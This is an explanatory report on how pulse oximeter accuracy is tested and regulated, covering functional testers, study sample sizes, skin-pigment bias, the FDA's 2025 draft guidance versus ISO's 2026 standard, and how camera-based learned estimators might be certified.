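Engineers also have functional testers, instruments with an artificial finger that returns light with a pulsation of any chosen size. Setting one to saturations from 100 down to 70 percent in steps of 5 would be much easier than lowering people's oxygen saturation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several aid organisations chose oximeters using these testers.

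A tester contains no blood. When an engineer sets it to 85 percent, it produces the R that its built-in curve assigns to 85, which is R = 1 on the textbook line. An oximeter that uses the textbook line will then show 85, and one that uses Maxim's curve, the other example given earlier, will show 80. The engineer can't tell from this which reading would be right on a person, because that depends on how R relates to saturation in living tissue, as measured by that particular sensor.

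Elmankabadi, Dove and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing pulse oximeter performance using a common functional tester versus controlled desaturation*, ran 12 oximeters on a popular tester, the Fluke ProSim 8, and compared the results with tests on at least 24 volunteers per device. The two sets of Arms values were almost unrelated, with an R² (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for) of 0.08. Six devices passed on the tester, with an Arms of 3 or less, but three of them failed on people. The $60 Biolight had the worst Arms of the 12 on people, 5.08, but scored 0.96 on the tester, while the Nonin instrument that was best on people failed on the tester.

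They also retested three oximeters with the manufacturer's own curve loaded into the tester. The Masimo MightySat's Arms dropped from 1.64 to 0.19 and the Nonin Onyx's from 2.61 to 0.42, because each device was now converting R back to saturation with the same curve that had produced it. A near-perfect score on this test shows that the electronics work and that the device reads R correctly, but it does not show whether the curve fits human beings.

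Testers are still useful for conditions that can't be safely created in volunteers. The FDA generally considers them unsuitable for establishing SpO2 accuracy, but accepts them for checking pulse rate and how a device performs when the pulsating part of the light falls to around 0.3 percent.

### How many people and how many readings

ISO's 2017 edition required at least 10 volunteers and 200 valid pairs of readings. The FDA's 2013 guidance also recommended about ten people, according to *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*. The foreword to ISO's 2026 edition mentions an increase in the number of volunteers but does not give the new minimum. It is probably 24. Al-Faruque reported that figure, and *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study that used the 2025 draft to plan its enrolment, gives the same minimum,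 with a quota for the lightest and darkest skin tones.

In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends a much larger test, with at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 pairs. At least 30 percent of the pairs should fall in each of three saturation bands: 70 to 80, 80 to 90 and 90 to 100 percent. Each person should contribute 17 to 30 pairs.

Errors from the same person resemble each other, so 200 pairs contain less information than 200 independent pairs would. The loss grows with the within-person correlation ρ, the share of the error variance that comes from differences between people. There is no loss when ρ is 0, and when ρ is 1 a second reading from the same volunteer adds no information.

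Suppose that n people each give m readings, and that the variance of a single error is σ². The part that differs between people, ρσ², shrinks only as more people take part. The rest, (1 − ρ)σ², shrinks with every reading. The variance of the average error is therefore

$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{nm} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

If all the readings were independent, the variance would be σ²/nm. Dividing the number of pairs by the expression in square brackets therefore gives the number of independent pairs that would estimate the bias equally well. With 20 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.5, the expression is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 200 pairs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

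Drawing 40 samples from each of the ten volunteers instead would raise the equivalent number of independent pairs only from 19 to 19.5, whereas recruiting ten more volunteers would raise it to 38. If the within-person correlation is 0.5, ten people cannot provide the equivalent of more than 20 independent pairs, however many samples the team draws.

| Design, with 20 pairs per person | Pairs | Independent pairs at ρ = 0.5 | Independent pairs at ρ = 0.3 |
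|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people (ISO 2017, FDA 2013) | 200 | 19 | 30 |
| 24 people (probably ISO 2026) | 480 | 46 | 72 |
| 150 people (FDA draft) | 3,000 | 286 | 448 |

Lee and colleagues measured the correlation within volunteers at 0.29 over the whole range and between 0.40 and 0.43 within each ten-point band. The overall figure is lower because their patch read high at the top of the range and low at the bottom, which added variation within every volunteer. At a correlation of 0.29, their 278 pairs are equivalent to about 38 independent pairs.

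Many papers treat repeated readings from the same person as independent, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Lee and colleagues resampled people rather than single pairs of readings, and their interval for the bias is 1.7 points wide. It would have been about 0.7 if they had treated the 278 pairs as independent. Kirszenblat and Edouard report a bias of 0.98 for the watch on the right wrist, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.32. That is almost exactly the width expected from 275 independent pairs, but the pairs came from 14 people. If errors within a person correlate about as much on the wrist as on the chest, a more realistic interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 1.9. Bubb and colleagues' interval for the ear sensor, from −0.2 to 0.0, is too narrow for the same reason.

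Correlation between errors from the same person reduces the effective sample size less for Arms than for bias. If the errors are normally distributed with no overall bias, and two errors from one person have correlation ρ, their squares have correlation ρ². When ρ is 0.5, the 200 pairs are worth about 35 independent pairs rather than 19. The FDA's comparisons of bias between groups don't benefit from this, because the precision of a bias estimate depends heavily on the number of people in each group.

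Part of the industry's objection to 150 volunteers is practical. Al-Faruque quotes two trade groups, AdvaMed and MDMA, warning that the laboratories able to run these studies could not test that many people for the whole US market, which might lead to shortages. The FDA suggests that manufacturers unsure how many people they need adjust the size of the study as results come in, but it still recommends at least 150.

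### Calibration volunteers, missing readings and movement

A large sample does not help if the algorithm was developed on data from the same people. The FDA recommends that the accuracy study exclude anyone who took part in developing the device's calibration curve. It also recommends that manufacturers enroll volunteers consecutively from the available pool, so that they cannot pick people who are easy to measure.

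Lee and colleagues followed the first of these rules by fitting their curve on five people, fixing it, and then testing it on the 12 others. Among the five, a quadratic curve had a root mean square error of 2.96 on the volunteers it was fitted to, and 3.19 when the team predicted each volunteer from a curve fitted to the other four. The gap is small because a quadratic has only three constants, too few to overfit to individual volunteers. A cubic curve had lower errors (2.65 and 2.87), but the team rejected it because its SpO2 rose with R below R = 0.72 and above R = 1.37, which makes no physical sense.

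Nobody can check a neural network by eye in this way, so the separation matters much more for learned estimators. The Withings watch uses one, though it touches the skin. Its network estimates saturation from eight seconds of signal from three light-emitting diodes, and the software combines this with an estimate based on R. Kirszenblat and Edouard trained the network on 34 people from two earlier desaturation studies and tested it on 14. They do not state whether anyone was in both groups. Per-person calibration would break the rule, because it fits the estimator to the same people researchers then test it on.

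Even under this rule, a network could pass by tracking heart rate instead of saturation. In both studies, saturation fell in the same steps in every run, and heart rate can rise as saturation falls, including in volunteers who were not in the training data.

Testers must also decide how to treat missing readings. Of 322 readings that should have been paired with a blood sample, the watch on the right wrist rejected 47 (14.6 percent) and the one on the left 78 (24.2 percent) because of poor signal or movement. Kirszenblat and Edouard left these out and calculated root mean square errors of 3.00 and 2.97 from the rest.

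A device should show nothing when it has no usable signal, but the readings that go missing are usually the ones that are hardest to get right. On the left wrist, the watch produced 94 readings for the 110 blood samples above 90 percent saturation, but only 72 for the 103 samples at or below 80 percent. Kirszenblat and Edouard attribute the left-wrist losses mainly to the blood draws, which were done on that arm. If the rejected readings had been off by 6 points, the overall errors would have been 3.6 on the right wrist and 3.9 on the left, both above the FDA's limit of 3.5 for reflectance sensors at the time.

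The FDA's draft guidance now recommends an "intention-to-diagnose" analysis, which includes every enrolled volunteer and every pair of values, even when one value is invalid or missing. The manufacturer reports how many pairs were incomplete and why. The draft has no rule for what error to assign to a missing reading, so manufacturers would have to propose one.

A device can also avoid missing readings by repeating an old one. When the signal was poor, Lee and colleagues' patch kept displaying its last valid value, with no time limit. None of the 278 pairs therefore counts as missing, though some of the readings may have been stale. An old value is still nearly right during a plateau, so repeating it adds little error in the test, but in use a patient could get worse while the displayed number stayed the same. Lee and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that the display should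 go blank after a set time. The FDA recommends that a device indicate when its value is out of date if it goes more than 30 seconds without an update.

Finally, volunteers in these studies sit or lie still, whereas patients move. The FDA recommends testing SpO2 accuracy in motion for every oximeter that monitors or records continuously, and for spot-check devices intended for use during movement. It lets manufacturers choose the movements but asks them to describe the type, size and frequency, and to justify the choice. Manufacturers may well choose gentle ones. Bubb and colleagues point out that oximeters sold as accurate in motion have usually been tested with small movements such as rubbing and tapping, which are very different from a patient walking around.

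The same recommendation would presumably apply to the chest patch, which monitors continuously, and to a camera that did the same. Lee and colleagues restricted their volunteers' movement, so the patch's Arms of 2.91 applies only to people keeping still.

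## Whether the tolerance is strict enough for patients with dark skin

Arms gives every pair of readings the same weight, regardless of which volunteer it came from. A device can therefore meet the limit and still read too high for most people with dark skin, which can hide a shortage of oxygen. Researchers have reported this error since at least 1991, but until recently the rules required little more than a couple of dark-skinned volunteers in each study. Two large hospital comparisons and much laboratory work have since persuaded both ISO and the FDA to ask for more, though they disagree about how much.

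### Laboratory and hospital evidence

Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) tested finger oximeters made by Nellcor, Novametrix and Nonin in a controlled desaturation study with 11 dark-skinned and 10 light-skinned volunteers. When SaO2 was between 60 and 70 percent, the devices read on average 3.6 points too high in the dark-skinned group and 0.4 points too high in the light-skinned group. The gap was smaller at higher saturations. The largest errors were below 70 percent, outside the range in which manufacturers claim accuracy, so the study could not show that doctors were missing sick patients. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* credits this laboratory with pointing out the skin-color bias well before it drew wide attention.

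Sjoding and colleagues (2020) searched hospital records for hypoxaemia that oximeters had missed. They paired oximeter readings with blood tests done within ten minutes for about 10,000 patients, from one university hospital and from intensive care units across the United States. Among pairs with an oximeter reading of 92 to 96 percent, they counted those with an SaO2 below 88 percent, a condition called occult (hidden) hypoxaemia. At the university hospital, it occurred in 11.7 percent of these pairs from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from white patients. In the intensive care units, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

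Hospital records give the patient's race, which is a poor guide to skin colour, and rarely identify the oximeter. Saturation can also change a good deal in ten minutes. But later studies of the same kind mostly found the same thing. Abrams (2025), in *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin*, a comment to the FDA from the US consumer group Public Citizen, summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues that pooled 15 studies with 207,464 patients. Black patients were 67 percent more likely than white patients to have hidden hypoxaemia (95 percent confidence interval 47 to 90), or about three more cases per hundred. Their readings were on average only about 1.2 points higher relative to the blood test.

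The FDA funded the EquiOx study to measure skin colour directly instead of relying on race. *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* (Abella, 2025) reports the results, which Carolyn Hendrickson of the University of California, San Francisco presented at a cardiology conference. The team collected 1,760 paired measurements from 631 critically ill adults, of whom 33 percent had light skin, 53 percent medium and 14 percent dark. The oximeters tended to read too low, with a median bias of −1.7 points. After statistical adjustment, the bias was −2.2 points for light skin, −1.8 for medium and −1.6 for dark.

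On average, then, the devices were slightly closer to the truth in dark-skinned patients, but a larger share of these patients' readings were too high, which Hendrickson called "the worrisome direction". The adjusted gap between dark and light skin was only half a point, and Hendrickson wanted further studies with more dark-skinned patients and more low saturations. The gap between Black and white patients was larger, at 0.9 points, and Asian patients had the least negative bias of any group, at −1.4. Race may therefore partly reflect factors other than pigment, such as differences in illness or circulation. The Arms for the whole cohort was 3.9, much worse than most oximeters achieve on healthy volunteers.

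*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), the largest study with measured skin colour, tested five inexpensive fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients at home. It collected 11,018 pairs from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units, and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin. At the same SaO2, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on a typical dark-skinned patient than on a typical light-skinned one, depending on the model.

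Those differences matter more than their size suggests, because the devices missed low oxygen levels more often in patients with dark skin. The home scheme told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. When SaO2 was 92 or less, the five models still showed more than 94 in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of measurements for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin. False alarms were more common in light-skinned patients.

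A small upward bias can have this effect because it pushes many more readings past a threshold that only the tail of the errors would otherwise reach. If a device's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, an upward bias of 1.5 points raises the share of readings above 94 percent from about 16 to 40 percent in patients whose true saturation is 92 percent.

The effect of skin pigment varies greatly between devices. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pools nine studies of a single oximeter, with over 10,000 data points. It found a statistically significant difference in bias between dark and light skin only at saturations of 70 to 80 percent, where the difference was 0.28 points. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (2024), nine of the 11 devices performed worse on the volunteers with the darkest skin.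 A regulator therefore has good reason to test each model separately.

### Why pigment changes the reading

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared. In theory the ratio of ratios cancels this out, because melanin dims the pulsating and steady parts of the signal by the same proportion.

The cancellation is exact only if each light-emitting diode emits a single wavelength. The red diode emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less light at longer red wavelengths, so the red pulsation becomes a smaller share of the steady red light. This lowers R and raises the displayed SpO2.

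The textbook line, SpO2 = 110 − 25R, shows roughly how large the effect could be. If R comes out 4 percent too small, the reading is 0.5 points too high at R = 0.5 (97.5 percent saturation) and 1.5 points too high at R = 1.5 (72.5 percent). The shift in R should also grow as saturation falls, because it depends on haemoglobin without oxygen. Both effects fit the pattern Bickler and colleagues found.

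Quaresima and colleagues show simulations by Bierman and colleagues in which the width of the emitted band affects the strength of the bias. Lasers emit a much narrower band than diodes, and *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that they removed the effect in a pilot study of nine darkly and nine lightly pigmented volunteers. A camera's colour filters let in a far broader band than a diode emits, so the same mechanism might matter more for a camera.

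This is probably only part of the explanation. Melanin also reduces the light that reaches the sensor, which weakens the signal, and poor circulation weakens it further. Abrams quotes researchers at UCSF's oximetry laboratory, who think that nobody yet fully understands the physics and physiology.

### How a pooled Arms can hide a biased device

The square of a pooled Arms is the average of the squares for each group, weighted by the number of readings. Suppose a device has a spread of 2 points in everyone, no bias in light-skinned volunteers, and a bias of +4 in dark-skinned ones, who make up a quarter of the readings. Its Arms is 2 in the first group and √(16 + 4), or about 4.5, in the second. Pooled, it is

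$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 20} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

This device would meet a limit of 3, although a dark-skinned patient at 88 percent would typically see a reading of 92.

More generally, if a share p of the readings comes from dark-skinned volunteers, the spread is s, and the device has no bias in anyone else, then the largest bias b that can pass a limit L is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{L^2 - s^2}{p}}$$

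If two of ten volunteers have dark skin and the spread is 2, an Arms limit of 4 would allow a bias of 7.7 points in that group. Lowering the limit to 3 would allow 5 points. Even with the lower limit and a third of the volunteers dark-skinned, the device could read 3.9 points too high for them. A lower limit and a more diverse study both help, but the groups still need to be compared directly.

Measured differences in Arms between groups tend to be small. In one analysis from the meta-analysis *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, pooled Arms was 3.00 for light skin, 2.91 for medium and 3.40 for dark. The English researchers found no consistent pattern in Arms across skin tones, because it mostly reflected random error.

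### Measuring skin colour

To compare accuracy across skin tones, researchers can group people using the Monk Skin Tone scale, a printed chart of ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). An assessor picks the shade closest to the person's skin. The scale is quick and cheap to use, and different assessors usually agree, but the FDA describes it as subjective and warns that it is not a proxy for race or ethnicity.

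The individual typology angle (ITA) comes from an instrument that shines light on the skin and analyses what comes back. The instrument reports L\*, the lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b\*, which is higher the yellower the skin is. The angle is then

$$ITA = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Skin with an L\* of 70 and a b\* of 15 has an ITA of 53 degrees. With an L\* of 35 and the same b\*, the ITA is −45 degrees. Researchers conventionally call skin very light at an ITA of 55 degrees or more, light from 41, intermediate from 28, tan from 10, brown from −30, and dark below that.

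The choice of method affects who counts as dark-skinned. The researchers who tested the 11 fingertip oximeters classified the same volunteers by eye, on a six-type scale that dermatologists use, and by ITA. Judged by eye, each device's test group included enough dark-skinned people to satisfy the FDA's 2013 guidance, but using an ITA cutoff of −30 degrees, nine of the 11 groups did not. A manufacturer who judged by eye could therefore fill the quota with people of medium-brown skin, in whom the bias would be smaller.

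The body site also matters, because ITA varies across the body. The back of the finger, under one of the clip's lamps, can be much darker than the fingertip pad on the other side.

### What the FDA and ISO ask for

Differential bias is the part of the error that depends on who is wearing the device. ISO's 2026 edition defines it as a "measure of the overall dependence of participant-specific mean bias to a factor". Testers average each volunteer's errors, then check how those averages change with a factor such as ITA. A device that reads 2 points high on everyone has a bias of 2 points and no differential bias. A device that reads 1 point low on light skin and 1 point high on dark skin may have no bias overall, but it has a differential bias of 2 points between those groups.

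The FDA's 2025 draft sorts volunteers by forehead skin tone into Monk groups 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Each group should contain at least a quarter of the participants and be at least 40 percent men and 40 percent women. At least half of the darkest group should have a forehead ITA of −50 degrees or lower, so that manufacturers can't fill it with people near its lighter edge. A study of 150 people would therefore need at least 38 in Monk groups 8 to 10, including at least 19 who meet the ITA threshold. The manufacturer should also measure ITA where the sensor's light enters the skin, and exclude people whose skin is uneven there or on the forehead.

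The device then has to pass two comparisons as well as the Arms limit. The largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups should be below 3.5 points when SaO2 is between 70 and 85 percent, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85. The same limits apply to the change in bias over 100 degrees of ITA at the sensor. As with Arms, the whole confidence interval must lie inside each limit. The FDA's draft does not explain the figures, but the limits are probably stricter at high saturations because clinicians make most of their decisions there.

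The 1.5-point limit may still be too loose. The English researchers point out that it is at the upper end of the differences they measured between patients with dark and light skin, which were accompanied by large gaps in missed hypoxaemia. The two groups were 90 degrees of ITA apart, so a 1.5-point difference between them would be about 1.7 points per 100 degrees if the relation were linear. Under the FDA's rule, only the worst of the five models would clearly exceed the limit on its measured value. The confidence requirement would probably fail some of the others, but only because a manufacturer would need a measured value comfortably below the limit.

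ISO's 2026 edition also requires manufacturers to determine differential bias, with volunteers chosen for "equal contributions across the range of skin pigmentation", but its foreword gives no limit for the bias and no quotas for the volunteers. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* gives the quotas in the 2025 draft of the revision: at least six of the 24 participants must be in the three darkest Monk categories and six in the lightest. The same paper describes the 2017 rule as two darkly pigmented people out of ten, while the English researchers write that the 2017 edition had no requirements related to skin tone. They may disagree because that edition included the study method only as advice.

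### Thirty-four oximeters under four sets of rules

In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, the laboratory at UCSF tested 34 common oximeters against both the existing rules and the expected new ones. It tested each device on at least 24 volunteers, at least a quarter of them dark-skinned, during controlled desaturation from 100 to 70 percent. The researchers recorded each volunteer's Monk category and ITA.

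| Rules | Minimum participants | Dark-skinned participants | Test of group differences | Devices that passed, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 2017 | 10 | Two, as advice | None | 28 |
| FDA 2013 | About 10 | Two, or 15 percent if that is more | None | 22 |
| ISO, as expected | 24 | Six in Monk 8–10 | Differential bias | 21 |
| FDA, as expected | 150 | A quarter in Monk 8–10 | Below 3.5 and 1.5 points, with confidence limits | 1 |

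The counts in the last column are for groups of 24 volunteers, regardless of the minimum group size in the rules. Six devices failed the old limit of 4, and another six failed when it was lowered to 3. The expected ISO rules, which combine an Arms limit with a differential bias criterion, excluded only one more device than the FDA's 2013 limit did.

Eleven of the 34 devices read higher relative to the blood test in dark-skinned than in light-skinned volunteers, with skin color measured on the back of the finger. The results for 18 devices, about half of those tested, changed with the choice of volunteers, so for these devices the result from a group of this size depends partly on chance.

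Small group sizes explain the single pass out of 34 at least as well as the possibility that nearly every oximeter on sale is unacceptable, since the researchers also found that more devices passed when they analysed more than 24 people. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that bias varies between people of the same skin colour with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that each of the two groups being compared contains a quarter of the volunteers. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups has to stay below 1.5 points.

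| Volunteers in the study | People in each group | Largest measured difference that passes | Chance of passing if the true difference is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | None | 0 |
| 60 | 15 | 0.4 | 40 percent |
| 100 | 25 | 0.7 | 65 percent |
| 150 | 38 | 0.8 | 83 percent |

With six people in each group, the margin of error alone is 1.7 points, so a device would fail even if its measured bias were the same in both. With 150 volunteers, a device whose true difference is half a point, about what EquiOx found, would pass roughly 80 percent of the time, which is the minimum the FDA recommends. The agency has not published this reasoning and may well have calculated the number differently, but 150 is a sensible order of magnitude for the test it proposes.

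The result depends on the assumed variation between people. If that variation is 1 point instead of 1.5, about 64 volunteers are enough for the same chance of passing, so a manufacturer with a very consistent device would be paying for more than twice as many volunteers as it needs.

### The arguments over the draft

The FDA's case is based on the harm to patients and the failure of its milder approach. Its 2022 advisory panel concluded that oximeters perform differently on dark and light skin and that this puts dark-skinned patients at greater risk. The 2013 guidance had only recommended including some dark-skinned volunteers in testing. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25 percent of FDA clearance summaries since 2016, compared with 4.1 percent before the guidance. A company could have tested a diverse group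 without mentioning it in the summary, but then a hospital choosing an oximeter would have had no way to know.

Manufacturers accept that testing should improve, but object to the FDA setting requirements that differ from ISO's. Their trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA call the figure of 150 arbitrary, and MDMA wants the FDA to withdraw the draft. According to Al-Faruque, both groups said that the agency had helped to write the revised ISO standard and should now adopt it. Medtronic, a large maker of oximeters, warned that departing from ISO would add inconsistency without making devices safer. MDMA also objected that the FDA's Monk groups differ from ISO's, which could leave the same oximeter with two sets of results on its label. The darkest group in the 2025 ISO draft was the same as the FDA's, so the difference is presumably among the lighter groups.

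The complaint about duplicate labels is reasonable, and the FDA could agree on the groups with little effort. The complaint about sample size is weaker. Twenty-four people are enough to estimate a difference in bias roughly and to catch a device that is badly wrong, but too few to show that the difference is below 1.5 points. Anyone who prefers ISO's sample size has to accept a looser test. But MDMA is right that the FDA has given no detailed statistical justification for 150, and the agency could address this by letting the number depend on the device.

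AdvaMed also brought up cheap oximeters for home use. If the FDA asks for the same large study for these as for hospital equipment, manufacturers may stop applying for clearance and sell them as "wellness" products, for fitness or flying. The draft does not apply to wellness devices, as MedTech Dive noted, and many oximeters sold in pharmacies and online are already in that category. Stricter rules could then leave more people using oximeters that no regulator has examined.

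ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), raised a different objection, that performance depends on the pulsatility of the tissue under the sensor as well as on pigmentation (McCarty (2025), in *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance*). Pulsatility is how strongly the blood volume in the tissue changes with each heartbeat. It drops when a patient is cold, in shock or on drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The English researchers cite evidence that poor circulation makes the pigment bias worse.

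This matters because healthy volunteers in a warm laboratory usually have a good pulse. A device could pass every comparison there and still read too high on a dark-skinned patient in shock. That is a reason to add a test at low pulsation while keeping the comparison by skin colour. The FDA asks manufacturers to report the range of pulsation in their volunteers, but its recommended accuracy test at low pulsation uses an artificial finger, which has no skin and so cannot show the combined effect of low pulsation and dark skin.

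Public Citizen supports the tougher tests and wants the FDA to go further on labels and enforcement. The draft suggests that devices that pass could carry a statement that they perform comparably across skin tones. Abrams would rather the label gave the measured difference between very light and very dark skin, with the number of people tested. The American Medical Association asked for explicit warnings on devices with a known bias.

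Abrams also asked the FDA to consider recalling the worst devices. Of 33 oximeters that the UCSF laboratory had tested by early 2025, 13 failed the 2013 accuracy limits and six had an Arms above 4, yet the agency had not recalled any oximeter for poor accuracy. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, since several inexpensive models did as well as expensive ones. In the draft, the FDA asks makers of oximeters already on the market to test them for differences between skin tones and submit the results. It plans to list the ones that do well but does not propose to remove the others from the market.

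Some companies are changing their products before the rules are final. Medtronic has FDA clearance for a new processor, Nell-EQ, which it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

### Which rules apply now

The FDA has not finalised its draft, so the 2013 guidance still stands. The device centre's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, included the oximeter guidance only among those "under construction". It has since moved up the list of priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it was a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA publishes documents in that tier if its resources permit.

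The status of the 2026 ISO edition in the United States is less certain. The FDA keeps a list of recognised standards, and a manufacturer can support an application by declaring conformity to one of them. When the agency cleared the Philips sensor in May 2026, the 2017 edition was still the one it recognised. The Federal Register announced another update to the list, Recognition List 066, in August, but it is unconfirmed whether that update added the 2026 edition.

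The draft guidance refers manufacturers to Annex EE of the 2017 edition for the study method. In the 2026 edition that method is in Annex DD, and Annex EE is about simulators and functional testers, so the FDA will have to revise at least that reference before it can adopt the new standard. Until then, a company that wants to sell the same oximeter in Europe and the United States may have to plan one study to meet the new ISO edition, the FDA's 2013 guidance, and the draft guidance, which could become final while the study is under way.

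## Three views on certifying contactless learned estimators

ISO and the FDA developed their accuracy requirements for devices that touch the skin, and researchers disagree about how to apply them to cameras. Some compare a camera's errors with ISO's limit and conclude that the best learned estimators already meet it. Others think a camera could qualify, but only after the kind of study that makers of finger clips carry out. A third group considers the finger-clip standard the wrong one for video. Some papers support more than one of these views.

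### The limit applies to any method

The Arms formula doesn't depend on how a device works. A nurse deciding whether to give oxygen needs an accurate reading, whether it comes from two diodes or a neural network. On this view, a camera should have to meet the same limit as a clip, with no extra requirements because its method is unusual.

Several groups have compared published camera errors with the limit and concluded that learned estimators already meet it. In *A survey of blood oxygen saturation assessment from video*, Wuyart, Abensur Vuillaume and colleagues (2025) write that a tolerable error is "already the case for the remote SpO2 estimates via convolutional neural networks", the type of network most common in image analysis. They give ISO's tolerance as 3 percent, although the 2017 edition they cite allows 4. This mistake makes their claim stronger, since the limit in the 2026 edition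 is almost certainly 3. But the claim is too broad, because their own tables include a network with a test error above 4.

*Contactless Blood Oxygen Saturation Estimation from Facial Videos Using Deep Learning* makes the same comparison for a single estimator. Cheng, So and their co-authors report a root mean square error of 1.71 percent and write that their results "exceed the international standard of 4% for an approved pulse oximeter", meaning that the errors are smaller. GoodBrother's *Audio- and Video-based AAL Applications* (2022), a white paper from a European research network on technology for assisted living, calls the errors of three camera studies "significantly lower than that required (<4%)" by ISO. *RGB camera-based simultaneous measurements of percutaneous arterial oxygen saturation, tissue oxygen saturation* describes tests of a colour camera on volunteers breathing varying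 amounts of oxygen and concludes that its precision was equivalent to that of an existing pulse oximeter.

### A calibration curve is also a fitted model

One objection to learned estimators is that they are not derived from the physics of blood, but the finger clip's constants also come from fitting data from volunteers. According to *Source–Detector Spectral Pairing-Related Inaccuracies in Pulse Oximetry*, a single calibration procedure for all oximeters is hardly conceivable.

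The two kinds of fitting have the same mathematical form. Let x be the input from a volunteer, y the reference saturation at that moment, and f the function that turns x into an estimate. Its adjustable constants are θ. A common way to choose them is to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

For a finger clip, x is the ratio of ratios, f may be a straight line, and θ has two constants. For the network that Cheng and So's team use as their benchmark, x is a map of colour values from 64 patches of the face over 225 video frames (about seven and a half seconds), and θ has about nine million constants. The sum also appears in the Arms formula, so training lowers the same kind of error that the standard limits, though only on the training data and relative to the reference used there.

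Manufacturers also keep their calibration curves secret, so an outside tester already has to judge a clip by its readings alone. If that is acceptable for a clip, it is hard to justify rejecting a network merely because no one can read its formula.

The argument establishes that a learned estimator is eligible for the same test, but not that the same amount of evidence is enough. Theory determines most of the clip's curve, leaving little for the volunteers' data to determine. It also lets engineers spot a bad fit, as Lee and colleagues did with their cubic curve. A network gets even the shape of its function from data, and its output may be wrong in a room or on a face unlike those in training, with nothing in the formula to reveal the error.

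Many camera methods also differ from a clip in that they are calibrated to each person. A manufacturer sets a clip's constants once, then sells it for use on people who weren't part of the calibration. In the camera studies that Molinaro and colleagues reviewed, researchers found the slope and intercept of the calibration line separately for each volunteer. *Non-Contact Measurement of Blood Oxygen Saturation Using Facial Video Without Reference Values* similarly criticizes earlier methods for needing a contact oximeter, the device the camera is meant to replace, to create a model for each person or group.

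In 2016, Philips claimed to have removed this dependence. According to Respiratory Therapy, the company measured light reflected from the foreheads of 41 healthy adults and said it was the first to show that contactless SpO2 could be calibrated across patients, without individual adjustments. This supports the comparison with the clip for a company's own camera system, but provides little evidence about an app that has to work on whatever phone the user owns. Wuyart and colleagues expect that a network might need adapting to each type of smartphone.

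### The standard prescribes a study as well as a limit

Those who want more evidence accept that the limit is neutral about technology, but argue that the test must be neutral too. *Continuous SpO2 Monitoring Using Reflectance Pulse Oximetry* (2025), a study of sensors worn on the wrist and upper arm during sleep, lists the conditions ISO and the FDA attach to the limit: a controlled desaturation study with blood samples, and displayed values based on data no more than 30 seconds old. An Arms from any other kind of study applies the same formula to different data, so a result below 4 does not mean the same thing.

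In *Should smartphone apps be used clinically as oximeters?* (2020), Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, and Trisha Greenhalgh, a primary care specialist, both at Oxford, assessed apps for which the user covers the phone's camera with a fingertip. DigiDoc, the maker of one app, claimed an error of 0 to 4 between 90 and 100 percent saturation. Tarassenko and Greenhalgh pointed out that a random number generator centred on 95, with errors of up to 4 either way, would produce plausible readings between 91 and 99. By a rough calculation, its root mean square error would be about 3.1 for a healthy person at 97 and about 20 for a patient at 75. A study must therefore include low saturations to distinguish such a generator from an oximeter.

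They also criticised a 2019 paper by Ding, Larson and Nassehi, who had trained a network on recordings from the DigiDoc type of set-up. Three of their objections apply equally to distant cameras:

- The volunteers lowered their saturation by holding their breath, which produced hardly any values between 70 and 85 percent.
- The training data did not appear to include the full range of skin types.
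- Nobody had tested the network on an independent dataset.

Tarassenko and Greenhalgh also objected that the researchers trained the network on all but one volunteer, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each volunteer. They wanted at least 20 percent of the volunteers in the test group. Larson replied that his team had also run the test with 20 percent held out and found no significant difference. This objection is weaker than the other three, because both designs test the network on people it was not trained on. Neither design tests it with another laboratory's phones, lighting and volunteers. Larson agreed that the apps were unproven at low saturations and should not be used to monitor COVID-19, and said his team had never claimed clinical precision.

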